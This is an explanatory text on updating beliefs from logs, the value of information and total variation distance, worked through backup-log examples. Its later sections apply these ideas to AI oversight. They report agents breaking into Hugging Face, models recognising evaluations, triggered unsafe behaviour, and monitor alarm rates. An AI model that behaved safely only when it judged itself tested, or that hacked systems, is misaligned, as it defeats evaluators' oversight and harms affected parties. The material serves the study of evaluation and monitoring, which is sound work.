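The remedy is to write down the probability of each report in each state and use these probabilities as the observation kernel. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, stress that the error comes from conditioning in a space that leaves out the reporter's choice, not from conditioning itself. But the probabilities of the reports can be hard to write down. Grünwald and Halpern point out that a reader may not know what else the reporter could have said, and may realise only after the report arrives that this matters.

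If the protocol is unknown, *Updating with incomplete observations* (de Cooman and Zaffalon, 2014) proposes keeping every protocol that fits what is known and calculating the belief under each. In the component example, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so after the report "B is sound" the chance that A is faulty lies between 0 and 1/2. If the reporter may also stay silent, the range is 0 to 1, because the reporter might name B only when A is faulty, or only when C is.

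A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. If the reporter has to speak, C is at least as likely as A to be faulty for every q, so a mechanic who can open only one of the two does at least as well by choosing C. This argument fails if the reporter may stay silent.

Van Ommen and colleagues look instead for the single forecast that does best under the least favourable protocol. With logarithmic or squared-error scoring, that forecast gives A a probability of 1/3 and the other unnamed component 2/3. These are also the probabilities for q = 1/2, but using them doesn't require believing that the reporter tosses a coin. A is faulty in a third of all cases, so a forecast that always gives it 1/3 has the same expected score for every q. The forecast is therefore reliable over both reports combined, though it may be wrong after each one. In some similar problems, the two scoring rules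 lead to different forecasts.

Reports that consist of probabilities are still harder to update on. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two Blue and two Red. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular Red area. A popular rule changes the old distribution as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy. This rule makes Blue more likely than Red for any reported odds except 1 to 1, so she could again predict the direction of the change before hearing the odds. Grünwald and Halpern show that even in simpler problems the rule almost never agrees with conditioning in the protocol-based space.

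### Gaps in a log

A log is a set of selected reports, and a missing entry is the least specific report possible, since on its face it rules out no state. Coarsening at random then requires that an entry be equally likely to go missing in every state. Suppose, as an illustration, that the line in the backup log disappears on 2% of nights with a sound backup and on 30% of nights with a corrupt one, perhaps because a failing disk causes both problems. Then

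P(corrupt | no line) = 0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.030/0.048 = 62.5%.

A reader who ignored the gap would have stayed at 10%. The gaps also change the meaning of the remaining lines. After "done", the probability of corruption is now 0.028/0.910, about 3.1% instead of 4.3%, because some of the bad nights that would have produced a "done" line leave a gap instead.

Entries can also be missing for a reason that the log records. In an example of Jaeger's, a doctor carries out a second medical test only if the first is positive. Whether the second result is missing depends only on the first result, which is in the file, so conditioning on "first test negative" is correct for a patient who didn't get the second test. But it would be wrong to assume that the share of positive results among the second tests that were done is the same as it would be among all patients. A log in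 which a quick check triggers a detailed one has the same structure.

If nobody knows why an entry is missing, de Cooman and Zaffalon recommend calculating the belief for every value the entry could have had and reporting the range. They apply this to a textbook model of lung disease, for a smoker with an abnormal X-ray whose other results are missing. The usual calculation gives a 65% chance of cancer. But some values of the missing results would make "no cancer" nine times as probable as cancer, and others would make cancer about 15 times as probable as "no cancer", so their method doesn't favor either diagnosis. This is more cautious than necessary if some of the entries are missing at random. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) therefore applies the cautious treatment only to the entries that an unknown process removed, and handles those missing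 at random in the usual way.

Sampling log entries doesn't bias estimates if the entries are chosen regardless of their content. Many logs instead keep every failure and only a fraction of the successes. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 fail, and the log keeps all the failures and 1% of the successes. The log then has 1,099 entries, 9.1% of them failures, although the true failure rate is 0.1%. Dividing each count by the proportion kept recovers the true rate, but this requires a record of those proportions.

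Truncation selects by time or length. A log limited to its last 1,000 lines loses the beginnings of long runs, and if a program retries when something goes wrong, the long runs are disproportionately the bad ones. A person can also choose the period. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the evaluation organisation METR, covers June 26 to July 13. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the scope to the single week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months.

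The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful evidence about the material inside the period, but not about the rest of the two months. Because the investigation reasonably concentrated on the attack, the proportion of misconduct in its records is a poor estimate of how often such agents misbehave.

When a program writes an entry only on failure, an empty log can mean that nothing failed or that the program never ran. Suppose the backup program writes only "error", and on 2% of nights it doesn't start, so there is no new backup. The probability that an empty log hides a missing or corrupt backup is then 0.0592/0.9412, about 6.3%. A line that says "started" would separate the two cases. With that line and no error, the probability is 4.3% again. Without it, the reader knows that there is no new backup, provided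 the logging works. Similarly, a low public count of AI incidents could reflect few incidents or few reports, since reporting incidents is still voluntary, according to a member of the US Congress quoted in The Indian Express.

Before updating on a log, a reader should therefore ask:

- Which entries could have appeared in each state, and could a bad result have appeared as easily as a good one?
- Who or what decided which entries to write, keep and pass on, and did the decision depend on anything the log doesn't record?
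- What can cause a gap or an empty log, and does anything show that the logging was working?
- What proportion of each kind of entry was kept?
- Who chose where the record begins and ends, and did they already know what had happened?
- Has anyone checked the true state in a sample of cases, including some with missing entries?
- Would the conclusion survive the least favourable values for the missing entries?
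- Could the system under observation have influenced what was recorded? (A later section deals with this case.)

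## How much an information source is worth for a decision

A reader who knows that "done" leaves a 4.3% chance of corruption still has to decide what to do. The value of the log is how much it improves the average outcome of that decision. That value depends on the reader's options and payoffs as well as on the observation kernel, so the same log can be useful to one reader and worthless to another.

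### The value of the backup log

Suppose the reader loses 1 by ordering a full check of the copy, which repairs any corruption, and loses 20 if corruption goes unrepaired. Without the log, the reader loses 1.00 a night by always checking and 0.10 × 20 = 2.00 a night on average by never checking, so checking every night is better.

With the log, the reader can choose an action for each line separately. Each entry below is the probability of a line multiplied by the expected loss after reading it.

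| | After "done" | After "error" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't check | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Check | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Better action for each line | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

The log cuts the expected loss from 1.00 to 0.86, so it is worth 0.14 a night. Randomising doesn't reduce the loss further. A reader who checks half the time after "done" loses 0.93 on average, halfway between the losses from never checking and always checking after "done".

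If unrepaired corruption adds 30 to the loss, leaving the copy alone after "done" contributes 0.04 × 30 = 1.20 to the expected loss, compared with 0.94 for checking. The reader should then check after both lines, as they would without the log, so the log is worth nothing for this decision. It still changes the reader's beliefs, but never by enough to change the action. A check is worthwhile when the probability of corruption exceeds 1/20 = 5% in the first case and 1/30 = 3.3% in the second. The probability after "done" is 4.3%, so checking after that line is worthwhile only in the second case.

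A reader who could observe the copy's true condition would check only the corrupt copies and lose 0.10, whether the loss from corruption is 20 or 30. Full observation is therefore worth 0.90 in both cases.

### Why free information cannot hurt a single decision maker

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give the general definition. If u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, the value of a source with readings y is

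V = E[max E[u(a, s) | y]] − max E[u(a, s)],

where both maxima are over actions. The first term is the expected payoff of an agent who picks the best action after each reading, and the second is the payoff of the best single action.

V is never negative. An agent with the source could ignore it and take the best uninformed action every time, so its best policy does at least as well. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) makes the same argument with a matrix like the one above. The total of the best entries in each column can't be worse than the total of any one row. V is therefore zero exactly when one action is optimal after every reading that can occur.

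The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct. An agent with a wrong kernel may act on a source it would have done better to ignore. The proof also assumes that obtaining and processing the information uses no resources, and that nothing else changes because the agent has it. This last assumption often fails when other parties are involved. A later section describes games in which information has unexpected effects even though the players share a payoff.

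If the source has a price, the agent should compare it with V. According to *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013), a difference like V only approximates the price of information. The difference is exact if payoffs are linear in money, as in the backup example.

The values of several sources don't simply add up. Suppose two states are equally likely, a correct guess pays 1, and each independent reading is right with probability 3/4. One reading gives an expected payoff of 0.75. After two readings, the agent is 90% confident if they agree, which happens 5/8 of the time, and has no idea if they disagree:

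5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The second reading is therefore worth nothing. A third raises the payoff to about 0.84, because the agent can then follow the majority.

An exercise in the same notes, based on work by Meyer, shows that a second test biased towards the first test's result can be better than an independent repetition. At the largest bias the exercise allows, the second test confirms every correct first reading and contradicts half of the incorrect ones. A contradiction therefore proves the first reading wrong, and the expected payoff rises to 0.875. Similarly, a second monitor that reviews the first one's verdicts may be more useful if its disagreements are reliable than if it is equally accurate whether the first verdict was right or wrong.

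### Garbling the log

So far the comparison has been for one decision at a time. To rank two sources for every decision, one needs the concept of a garbling, a noisier signal that someone could produce from another signal without knowing the state. A source with readings z is a garbling of a source with readings y if there is a table of probabilities γ(z | y) such that, for every state s,

P(z | s) = Σ γ(z | y) P(y | s),

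where the sum runs over all readings y. The table must be the same in every state. If neither source has any noise, garbling just means merging cells of the partition.

In this example, the program leaves the log empty instead of writing "done", so an empty log at first means exactly what "done" meant. A fault then starts to delete each error line with probability one half. The example uses an empty log because, if the program still wrote "done" on all other nights, a missing line would reveal the error and the reader would lose nothing. The table γ turns "error" into "error" or an empty log with equal probability, and leaves an empty log empty. Given an empty log, the probability of corruption is now 0.07/0.97 = 7.2%.

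The reader's smallest expected loss depends as follows on what unrepaired corruption costs.

| Cost of corruption | No log | Half of the error lines | All error lines | Full observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The damaged log is never better than the complete one, but how much worse it is depends on the loss from corruption. Deleting half the lines removes half of the log's value when that loss is 5 or 10, and all of it when the loss is 20. The complete log is most valuable, at 0.54, when the loss is 10. At that loss, a reader without a log would be indifferent between always checking and never checking, so even moderate evidence is useful.

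### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved that source Y is at least as good as source Z for every prior and every decision problem if and only if Z is a garbling of Y. He published the main results in 1951 and 1953. According to *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024), he credited the idea of comparing sources this way to unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and one of the theorems to Sherman and Stein.

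One direction is easy to prove. If Z is a garbling of Y, someone who observes y can imitate any policy for Z by drawing z at random from the table γ(z | y) and following the policy for that z. In every state, each action then has the same probability as under the original policy, so the expected payoff is the same. The best policy for Y is therefore at least as good as any policy for Z.

The other direction requires a decision problem in which Z is strictly better whenever Z is not a garbling of Y. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* finds one as follows, for finitely many states and readings:

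1. Let the available actions be the possible readings of Z. The owner of Z can simply announce what Z shows, which produces a certain probability of each action in each state.
2. The owner of Y can't produce the same probabilities. A policy that did so would be exactly the table γ that makes Z a garbling of Y.
3. The sets of probabilities that the owner of Y can produce form a closed convex set, because the owner can randomise between policies. A hyperplane therefore separates this set from what the owner of Z produces.
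4. The coefficients of the hyperplane assign a number to each pair of an action and a state. With these numbers as payoffs and a uniform prior, the owner of Z does strictly better.

In terms of beliefs, the theorem is that a better source spreads the posteriors further apart without changing their average. An empty entry in the damaged log gives a 7.2% chance of corruption. The complete log splits those nights into a small group with a 100% chance and a large group with a 4.3% chance, and the average over all of those nights is still 7.2%. Spreading beliefs out can't reduce the expected payoff, because the best payoff is the maximum of a set of linear functions of the belief, as in POMDP planning, and is therefore convex.

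If a ranking holds for one prior that gives every state a positive probability, it holds for every prior. So two people who disagree about how often backups go bad must still agree on whether one log is better than another for every purpose.

### Sources that cannot be ranked

Most pairs of sources are not ranked, because neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose that alarm A detects 90% of corrupt backups and never gives a false alarm, while alarm B detects all of them but also goes off for 10% of sound backups. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) uses a pair with these error rates. If a backup has a 10% chance of being corrupt and checking it adds a loss of 1, the expected losses are as follows.

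| Cost of corruption | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Alarm A never goes off for a sound backup, so it wastes no checks and is better when undetected corruption does little harm, while alarm B catches every corrupt backup and is better when undetected corruption does serious harm. If A goes off, the backup is certainly corrupt, and if B stays silent, the backup is certainly sound. A garbling only averages beliefs and can't create a new certainty. Since each alarm can give a certainty that the other can't, neither is a garbling of the other.

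Mutual information, which measures in bits how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state on average, cannot settle such cases. A garbling never has more mutual information than the original source, but a source with less mutual information is not always a garbling of the one with more, and it can be better for the decision at hand. In an example adapted from Rauh and colleagues, a machine has no fault, a fault in part B or a fault in part C. A mechanic can replace one part, and gains 1 if that part is faulty and 0 otherwise.

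| State | Probability | Source 1 shows 0 | Source 2 shows 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3/8 | 2/3 of the time | always |
| Fault in B | 3/8 | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Fault in C | 1/4 | never | never |

Source 2 provides about 0.66 bits of information about the state, and source 1 only about 0.31. But a mechanic with source 1 can replace B after a 0 and C after a 1, for an expected gain of 1/2. With source 2, the mechanic can't do better than always replacing B, which has an expected gain of 3/8 and requires no source. Most of the information in source 2 is about whether there is a fault, which doesn't matter here because replacing a part of a sound machine gains nothing.

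In this example, source 2 is worse than source 1 for the mechanic's decision, even though the two are equally good for answering "is C faulty?" and source 1 provides no other information. Each source shows 1 whenever C is faulty and a third of the time when it isn't. Source 1's misleading 1s are equally likely whether B is faulty or there is no fault. Source 2 never shows 1 when there is no fault, but shows it two thirds of the time when B is faulty, which is when a misleading reading does the mechanic the most harm.

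Modifying source 2 to blur the difference between "no fault" and "fault in B" before it takes its reading would produce source 1. Rauh and colleagues show that blurring a source's input can make it more useful for a decision, although adding noise to its output never does.

### What the graph alone can settle

All of these calculations need the probabilities and payoffs. Sometimes the graph of who sees what is enough to show that an observation has no value. An influence diagram is a graph like those in the section on information structures, with nodes for payoffs added. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a test for diagrams with a single decision. It uses d-separation, which determines whether a path in the graph can carry information given what the agent knows:

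- a variable on the path with an arrow in and an arrow out, or with two arrows out, blocks the path if the agent knows its value;
- a variable where two arrows meet blocks the path unless the agent knows its value or the value of something it influences.

The test for whether a variable X that the decision doesn't influence could be worth observing starts by adding an arrow from X to the decision. X can have positive value only if some path between X and a payoff that the decision influences is unblocked, given the decision and the agent's other observations. If there is such a path, some probabilities and payoffs make X valuable, but the actual ones may not. For example, the log passes this test but is worth nothing when corruption reduces the payoff by 30.

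If the reader already has the log, an e-mailed copy of the log line can't add any value, because the only path from the copy to the loss runs through the log line itself. A separate test of the disk might add value, because its path to the loss runs through the condition of the backup, which the reader doesn't know.

The rule about meeting arrows explains why a fact that seems irrelevant can be useful. Suppose the backup program uses a thorough check on half of the nights, chosen at random, and a quick one on the others. The thorough check detects every corruption, the quick one misses 80% of them, and on average 4% of nights have an undetected corruption. The type of check reveals nothing about the backup by itself, but its arrow meets the arrow from the backup's condition at the log line, so a reader who knows the log line can gain from also knowing the type of check. If "done" came from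 a thorough check, the backup is certainly sound, but if it came from a quick one, the reader should order a full check.

| What the reader observes | Loss if corruption costs 20 | Loss if corruption costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type of check only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log only | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the penalty for corruption is 30, each of the two observations is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 0.45. Someone who tested possible log fields one at a time would reject both.

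Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. Gender influences none of these, so it can't improve the predictions, while the school can. By the same test, race has no value once the school is known. But an optimal predictor can still respond to race, because a different race could have led to a different school and so to a different prediction. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, and it disappears if the predictor no longer sees the school. An agent's choices can therefore depend on a fact even when knowing that fact has no value for the agent.

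van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the test to several decisions. Their method removes one useless information link at a time, since removing one can make another useless. An observation can have positive value if and only if its link survives. The result requires the diagram to be soluble, which means that the decisions can be put in an order in which each optimal rule can be found without knowing the rules for the earlier ones. An agent with perfect recall always satisfies this.

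The extended test covers only observations of chance variables. If applied to an agent's memories of its own decisions, it can indicate that a memory has value when it has none. For example, if an agent only has to make two choices match, the removal procedure keeps the link from the first choice to the second, but remembering the first choice has no value because the agent can fix both in advance.

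### Ranking sources in other settings

Blackwell's theorem describes one agent with a prior who receives one reading from a known source. Work from 2025 and 2026 changes these assumptions.

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, ask which other rankings of sources can be described in two equivalent ways, by the sources' value for some class of problems and by how additional information changes beliefs. If agents update by Bayes' rule, Blackwell's ranking is the least strict one that can be described both ways. Lehmann's ranking compares more pairs of sources because it considers only problems in which higher states favour higher actions, but it can't be described both ways.

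*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a decision maker who has no prior but learns the exact long-run frequency of every reading. The decision maker judges each action by its expected payoff under the least favourable state probabilities that fit these frequencies. Source Y is at least as good as source Z for every such problem if and only if some matrix converts Y's kernel into Z's. Unlike a garbling table, this matrix may contain negative numbers, so Rosenthal's ranking compares more pairs of sources than Blackwell's.

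Alarms A and B are equally good in this sense. If c is the rate of corruption, A goes off on a proportion 0.9c of nights and B on a proportion 0.1 + 0.9c, so either frequency determines c exactly. The original backup log is much worse, because even if it shows "done" on 94% of nights forever, the rate of unnoticed corruption could be anything from 0 to 94%. This ranking applies to decisions about the whole population of backups, such as whether to replace the backup program. The differences between A and B still matter for deciding which of tonight's copies to check.

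**Several decision makers.** *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies Blackwell's theorem to groups of language models that answer multiple-choice questions by voting or debate. The result of any vote or debate depends only on the agents' private information, so it is a garbling of their pooled information. It therefore cannot outperform the best decision rule that uses all the pooled information.

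Pooling is rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues multiply the agents' probabilities for each answer and rescale the products to sum to 1. Suppose two agents give answer X a probability of 60% and a third gives it 10%, with Y the only alternative. A majority vote chooses X, but the products are 0.036 for X and 0.144 for Y, so multiplication gives Y a probability of 80%, because the third agent's evidence is much stronger.

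Multiplication is correct if the agents start from a uniform prior and their information is independent given the right answer. Models trained on much the same text violate the independence condition, which makes the result overconfident. Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing voting and debate methods on six benchmarks. The theorem assumes ideal Bayesian agents, so debate could still help a real model make better use of information it already has.

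A reader may receive reports from many sources without knowing which source sent each one. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares such a "source-blind" reader with a "source-aware" one. In one example, three sources are equally common. One always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the third always reports the true state.

The source-aware reader learns the state a third of the time and otherwise learns nothing. The source-blind reader knows only that each report is right with probability 2/3. If the states are equally likely and a correct guess scores 1, both readers have an expected score of 2/3 from a single report. But if a wrong guess loses 3 and the reader may abstain, the source-aware reader's expected score is 1/3, while the source-blind reader should always abstain and scores 0. A source-aware reader can never do worse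 than a source-blind one, because it can ignore the source labels.

More data can make up for missing labels. Immorlica and colleagues assume two states, two possible reports and no source that is misleading on average. Let ε be the sum of the average source's probabilities of being right in the two states, minus 1. With enough data, the source-blind reader needs at most

2 log(1 − ε) / log(1 − ε²)

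times as many reports. If the average source is right 75% of the time in both states, this factor is about 4.8, and if it is right 51% of the time, the factor is about 101. (Immorlica and colleagues print 8 and 200 for these cases, which match the looser bound 4/ε.) If some sources systematically report the opposite of the truth, there is no such limit. Honest and dishonest reports can then cancel out completely for the source-blind reader, while the source-aware reader learns from both.

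Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, studies a reader who can consult only one of several sources, but chooses it after learning what the decision is. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Source 1 reveals whether the state is the first, and source 2 reveals whether it is the third. With a benchmark source, a fair coin toss selects one of the two, and the reader sees which was selected and what it reveals. If the reader earns 1 for correctly saying whether the state is the first, the expected payoff is 1 with source 1, 2/3 with source 2 and 5/6 with the benchmark. If the question is about the third state, the payoffs for sources 1 and 2 are swapped. Neither source beats the benchmark for both questions, but a reader who can choose between them does at least as well as with the benchmark for every decision.

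Wang proves that this example is typical. A choice between two sources is at least as good as a benchmark for every decision if and only if the benchmark is a garbling of some lottery between the two that reveals which source it picked. The odds of the lottery don't depend on the decision, even though the reader's choice of source does. Wang gives a counterexample with four states to the corresponding result for Lehmann's ranking. That result does hold, under some conditions on the sources, if the reader has to use the same source for several decisions at once.

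Wang also measures how much worse one set of sources can be than another when it doesn't match the other for every decision. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss equals the smallest error with which lotteries over the first set can imitate lotteries over the second. The error is a total variation distance, which the next section defines.

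## How well an observer can tell two situations apart

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different two situations look to an observer. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to the same event. If a history h has probability P(h) in the first situation and Q(h) in the second,

TV = max |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|,

where the maximum is over all sets E of histories and the sum is over all histories. The best E contains exactly the histories that are more probable in the first situation. A TV of 0 means that the situations look the same to the observer, and a TV of 1 means that the history always reveals which one it is.

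In the backup example, a sound backup always produces "done", while a corrupt one produces "error" 60% of the time and "done" the other 40%. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is therefore 0.6.

### A limit on tests and a limit on actions

Suppose the two situations are equally likely, and a test names the first after any history in E and the second after any other. Its probability of error is

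½ (1 − P(E)) + ½ Q(E) = ½ − ½ (P(E) − Q(E)) ≥ (1 − TV)/2.

A test that always names the situation in which the history is more probable reaches this limit. For the backup log the limit is 20%, because if half of all backups were corrupt, the best reader would miss 40% of the corrupt ones and make no mistakes about the sound ones. The smallest error is different when the priors are unequal. At the actual corruption rate of 10%, a reader who trusts "done" is wrong on 4% of nights.

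TV also limits what an agent can do. If a policy takes action a with probability π(a | h) after history h, the probabilities of a in the two situations differ by

Σ π(a | h) (P(h) − Q(h)).

Because π(a | h) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the policy takes the action after every history that is more probable in the first situation and never otherwise. The sum then equals the TV, so under any policy, the probability of an action can differ between the two situations by at most the TV. A reader of the log can rerun corrupt backups at most 60 percentage points more often than sound ones, and the policy "run it again after 'error'" reaches this limit. Further analysis of the log can't raise the limit, because its result is a garbling of the log.

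For an agent that acts several times, the relevant histories are those its own policy produces before the action. In the tiger problem, the total variation distance (TV) between "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" is 0 for an agent that opens a door immediately. If the agent first listens once, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, the TV is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

### How weak cues add up

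Suppose a cue, such as a certain turn of phrase, appears with probability 0.5 in the first situation and 0.6 in the second. The TV between the two situations is then 0.1 for this cue, so an observer who sees only this cue guesses wrong 45% of the time. If there are many cues like this and they are independent within each situation, the observer should count them and guess the second situation if more than about 55% appear. With a hundred cues, the chance that at least 56 appear is 0.821 in the second situation and 0.136 in the first, which gives a TV of 0.685.

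| Independent cues | TV | Smallest error with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.685 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.96 | 2% |

If the difference between the two probabilities were half as large, the observer would need about four times as many cues to do equally well.

Evidence can grow at different rates for two cues with the same TV. A cue that never appears in the first situation and appears 10% of the time in the second also has a TV of 0.1, but seeing it once is enough to identify the second situation. After ten independent chances to see it, the TV is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the cue above. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that m independent observations, each with a TV of τ, together have a TV of at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m. This cue reaches that bound.

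Independence matters because a hundred copies of a cue with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 still have a combined TV of only 0.1. In real conversations, features such as formatting and tone tend to occur together, so counting them separately overstates the evidence.

### A model that might tell a test from real use

Developers test AI systems before release and assume that the results are evidence of how the systems will behave in real use. The limit on actions shows when this is justified. Suppose the TV between a model's histories in tests and in real use is 0.05. If the model takes some harmful action in 1% of tests, it takes that action in at most 6% of real cases, whatever its policy. The limit applies to any change in behaviour, including one caused by real users asking for different things. But over a long task, the cues that distinguish tests from real use can add up to a TV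 near 1, and the limit then rules out almost nothing.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, states a similar limit in terms of mutual information. A hidden variable R, the regime, is either "evaluation" or "deployment". The model receives a history Z whose distribution depends on R, and chooses an action A on the basis of Z alone. The action causes a loss between 0 and B. If the regimes are equally likely, the expected losses in the two regimes differ by at most

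B √(2 I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information between history and regime in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof has three steps:

1. The losses differ by at most B times the TV between the actions in the two regimes.
2. That TV is at most √(2 I(A; R)).
3. I(A; R) is at most I(Z; R), because the model chooses its action from the history.

For the single weak cue above, the mutual information is about 0.005 nats and the limit is 0.101B, almost the same as the limit from the TV. When the mutual information is above half a nat (0.72 bits), the limit exceeds B and so rules nothing out.

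The first step also assumes that the same action causes the same loss in both regimes, but Santos-Grueiro's definitions don't include this assumption. Suppose a model deletes a file both in a sandboxed test and in real use. The deletion does no harm in the test but causes a loss of B in real use, so the losses differ by B even though the model has no information about the regime. The companion paper *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by bounding the difference in actions instead of losses.

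Santos-Grueiro argues that if a model can learn anything during a test about whether it is being tested, finite testing can't in general separate a safe model from one that is safe only when tested. But his bound implies that if the model can learn only a little about this, its behaviour can differ only slightly between testing and deployment. Whether a slight difference is acceptable depends on the action, since some actions would be disastrous even at a rate of one in a thousand.

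Srivastava approaches the problem from the evaluator's side. Two models behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one is safe and the other is not. A trigger need not have anything to do with recognising tests. In one of his examples it is snow, which a self-driving car rarely meets in testing but meets on almost every trip in some regions. If a proportion ε of test inputs are triggers, one test distinguishes the models with a TV of at most ε. After m independent tests, any estimate of the loss in real use is wrong on average, over the two models, by at least

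(δL/4) (1 − ε)^m,

where δ is the proportion of triggers in real use and L is the extra loss on each. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and 500 tests, this is about 0.076. The evaluator would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting even one trigger.

### Measurements of how well models recognise tests

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of histories in the two situations measures how much information is available to tell them apart. A classifier can extract some of this information, but its detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than the TV. A model uses the information if its actions vary with it, and the probability of any action can't differ between the two situations by more than the TV. As with the probes for beliefs, an outside classifier's ability to extract the information doesn't prove that the model uses it.

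In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript receives a higher "evaluation" score than a random real-use one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

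An AUROC implies a minimum TV. If no threshold on the scores separates the two groups by more than TV, the AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, and therefore

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 (1 − AUROC)).

The scores of 0.76 and 0.89 imply total variation distances of at least 0.31 and 0.53. Taken at face value, this means the transcripts contain enough information for a policy to make the probability of some action differ between the two situations by those amounts. But the models judged finished transcripts, and a model in the middle of a task has seen only part of one.

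Some of the difference also comes from how researchers collect transcripts. Every judge rated real-use transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. Public transcripts are unlikely to match any developer's traffic. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests without being asked, assuming it answers honestly. Better questions might extract more information from the transcripts, so the results aren't an upper limit on how much is present.

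Other researchers study the models' internal activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) obtained an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model tested. It found some separation even before the models had learned to follow instructions. Models that represented the distinction better internally also tended to mention it more often in their output.

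Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they wrote this in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and wrongly in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions examined in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Every model therefore wrote it at least 33.5 percentage points more often in the test, although the tasks also differed.

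None of this shows that recognition changes what a model does. Li and colleagues cite experiments that come closer to showing this. When researchers altered the activations that represent the distinction, safety-relevant behaviour also changed.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments show that whether a cue can be extracted from a model's activations can differ from whether the model uses it. The experiments use two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and simple cues that stand in for the regime: a user's stated belief that the Earth is flat, the year in the prompt, or a debug tag. Training penalized final-layer activations from which a small neural network, the probe, could predict the cue.

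With Qwen and the flat-Earth cue, the probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the maximum penalty, but the model kept giving the false answer until the penalty was near its maximum, so it was still using information that this probe could no longer extract. With Llama, the false answer disappeared while the probe still worked, then returned under a stronger penalty. With Qwen and the year cue, the penalty changed neither the probe's accuracy nor the behaviour. These experiments are very small. Each measured the unwanted behaviour on one fixed prompt with no randomness in the output, and none used a real difference between testing and deployment.

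### What an alarm means when bad runs are rare

A monitor that judges another system's runs has to tell good runs from bad ones. Suppose it raises an alarm on 90% of bad runs and 1% of good ones. The total variation distance between its verdicts on good and bad runs is then 0.89, and if the two kinds were equally common, it would be wrong only 5.5% of the time. But if one run in a thousand is bad, 100,000 runs include 100 bad ones, which produce 90 alarms, and 99,900 good ones, which produce 999. Only 90 of those 1,089 alarms, or 8.3%, are for bad runs.

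| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Proportion of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Two such monitors must agree | 81% | 0.01% | 89% |

When bad runs are rare, reducing false alarms improves this proportion far more than improving detection does. The last row assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent among good runs and among bad runs. If both monitors always made the same mistakes, the second would add no information.

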